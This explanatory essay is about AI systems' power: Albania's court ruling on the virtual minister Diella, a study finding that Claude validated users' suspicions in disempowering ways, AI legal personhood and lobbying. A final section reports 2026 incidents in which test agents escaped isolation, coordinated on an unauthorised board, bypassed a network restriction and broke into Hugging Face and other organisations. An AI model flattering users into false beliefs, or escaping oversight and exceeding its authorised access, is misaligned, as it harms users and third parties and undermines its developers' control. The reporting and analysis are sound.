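Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that mention Diella. The court refused in October 2026, with two judges dissenting. In the reasons it published a month later, it held that Diella is a program with no legal capacity or rights of its own (*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*, 2026). It also held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official who legally holds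 the power remains accountable for what the system does (24 Orë, *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja*, 2026). The court called for human oversight and for a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data (Radio Nacional, *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin*, 2026).

The ruling makes clear who would answer for Diella's mistakes, but it can't guarantee that this person would make the decisions. An official who signs forty of its recommendations a day without reading them has only formal power. For a similar reason, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues object to treating AI as a tool. They argue that the law then often recognizes the power of these systems only after design choices have changed how institutions work. Their objection is good in general, but it has little force in the case of Diella, which has yet to start work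 as a minister.

### Measuring power over users

Lazar measures power over people by its degree (how much it can affect someone), its scope (how much of their life it covers) and its concentration (how many people are subject to the same power). Robodebt could greatly affect people's finances, but its scope was narrow. A feed usually has little power over any one user, but a single company can rank posts for billions of people.

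Small effects can add up. Suppose ten million voters are evenly divided between two candidates, and a system persuades one voter in 500 to switch to the candidate it favours. Hardly anyone would notice a change among their friends, but the candidate would win by 40,000 votes.

A system can also affect people by changing what they can do, without persuading them. When an image generator refuses to draw a celebrity's face, it removes that option for all its users. OpenAI and other developers describe such refusals as a way to align models with human values. Lazar accepts that this is partly true but points out that developers are also using the models to govern their users.

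Chatbots could influence people more strongly than feeds do, and on more subjects, since some people ask them about their marriage, health and job in the same week. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for harmful influence of this kind in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

### What counted as disempowerment

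Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, someone who wants to protect a local forest but is short of time might ask a chatbot to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misrepresents their view and they send it anyway, their action does not express their values, even though they could have written a more accurate comment themselves.

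Losing a skill does not in itself count as disempowerment under this definition. A sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars but has satellite navigation can still get where they want to go. Taking advice doesn't count either, unless it leads someone to false beliefs or to choices that don't fit their values. The definition is also much narrower than that of gradual disempowerment, because it covers only one person in one situation.

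A person's deeper values are rarely clear from a conversation, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe".

| What the models looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
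| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Any moderate or severe potential, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

The severe cases are rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. Some users became convinced that people were spying on them and cut off relationships. Others sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

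Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. More often, users asked it to confirm a suspicion, it did, and they returned with a larger one. Claude influenced these users, but it did not push them in a common direction. People who become more convinced of different conspiracy theories do not form a voting bloc, so the danger to them is greater than the danger to anyone's political power. That would change if a company trained its model to favour one side.

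Among the conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of positive ratings than average. Training models simply to please people might therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

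### What transcripts cannot show

Measuring Claude's power in Dahl's way requires knowing what users would have done without it, which a transcript cannot show. A man who sends an angry message drafted by Claude might have written an angrier one himself. Transcripts also usually end before anyone knows the result, and people who regret a decision may never return to tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low.

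The rating method could also make the figures too high, because a few mistakes matter a lot when events are this rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up 0.05 percentage points of the 0.076%, or about two thirds. More than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The study is good evidence that such conversations happen and cluster in personal matters, but only a rough guide to how common they are.

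The share of worrying conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this result comes only from conversations that users chose to rate. The models could have changed, more vulnerable people may have started to give ratings, or people may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What the law lets an AI system do

Albania's opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made it easier to commit fraud. Under current law, they would have to arrest a person. An AI system cannot own property, sue or be sued, so Diella could not be a defendant when the actress whose face and voice were the model for its avatar sued the government over the use of her image.

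Software can make contracts, but these bind only the people or companies that use it. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, which recognises a contract between two programs even if no human reviewed it. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers, the airline tried to avoid responsibility by suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

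Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and inanimate objects, and in 2024 Utah forbade its public bodies to recognise it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, House Bill 469, would also bar AI systems from owning property, marrying or managing a company. These measures mostly confirm existing American law, which did not treat AI systems as persons.

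They also let people hold money on an agent's behalf. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted jokes and odd prophecies on social media. Admirers then sent it cryptocurrency worth more than a million dollars on paper. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet. Truth Terminal attracted the money without any legal standing, but could spend it only with Ayrey's consent. The A-corps discussed in *How to Count AIs* would give such arrangements a regular legal form, again with human owners.

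Cryptocurrency could in principle let an agent control money without someone like Ayrey. Anyone who has the secret key to a wallet can spend what is in it, and a program can store a key. But an agent could not go to court if a thief copied the key, and it would need a person or a company to open a bank account or rent an office for it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a gap in American company law might allow software to control a company with no human members. Even if he is right, a legislature could close the gap as soon as somebody used it.

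### The companies' political influence

Companies have legal powers that their models lack, and they can also lobby and pay for political campaigns. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The industry is divided on regulation, however, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that wants stronger rules.

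AI companies have helped to shape the law in California. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The governor had his own concerns about SB 1047, so we can't tell from the two outcomes how much the companies' views counted. The industry has also failed to get what it wanted at the federal level. Many technology companies supported a proposed ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

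On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In effect, the companies helped write their own rules. They could have had none, since Trump had rejected AI guardrails two weeks earlier.

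This influence does not seem to come directly from the models' competence. If it did, the companies with the best models should have the most influence, but Nvidia, whose importance comes from its chips, signed the accord alongside the others. The cryptocurrency industry also gained a good deal of influence in Washington without AI. Its fund, Fairshake, spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, and Leading the Future follows the same approach. Lobbyists presumably use chatbots to draft their papers, but nobody has shown that this affects the results.

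Competence still matters indirectly. Investors and customers fund AI companies because the models are good or because they expect them to improve. Governments also see AI as important to their economies and armies, which gives AI companies access to officials that few others have. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the United Nations Security Council, an invitation that a cryptocurrency fund would struggle to get even though it can buy advertisements.

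### Agents that entered other people's systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find security weaknesses. From 11 to 13 July, agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

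Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Ten days later, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, in some cases as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

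The companies responded by restricting their own systems. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

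Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Federal Trade Commission also confirmed a wider investigation of AI companies, which had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the incident cannot have caused it.

These incidents are the clearest evidence so far that technical skill can get AI agents into real systems without legal standing, money or anyone's permission. They are also partial evidence that copies of a model will act together against their owner's instructions. More than half of the agents in the Hugging Face case did so, but they all belonged to one company and were taking the same test. Copies working for rival firms would have had to find each other first.

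The agents did not turn this access into lasting control. They ran on their developers' computers, so the developers could stop them, and none is known to have kept any money or hold over the organisations it entered. Most don't seem to have been trying to, so nobody has seen what would happen if agents this capable tried to stay hidden and keep what they had taken. The record also leaves out any intrusions that nobody has detected. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify the agents as its own, even though the victim had already gone public.

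More capable models may make such attacks more often. The UK's AI Security Institute switched off some safeguards on an early version of GPT-6 Astra and ran it in a simulation. The model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the released version has safeguards that the test version lacked.

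Stopping the agents was also easier than it might be in future. OpenAI lost time and a product launch when it paused its systems, but its customers could keep using the models it had already released. An organisation that depended on its agents would find it much harder to switch them off, even if it knew they had broken into someone else's computers.
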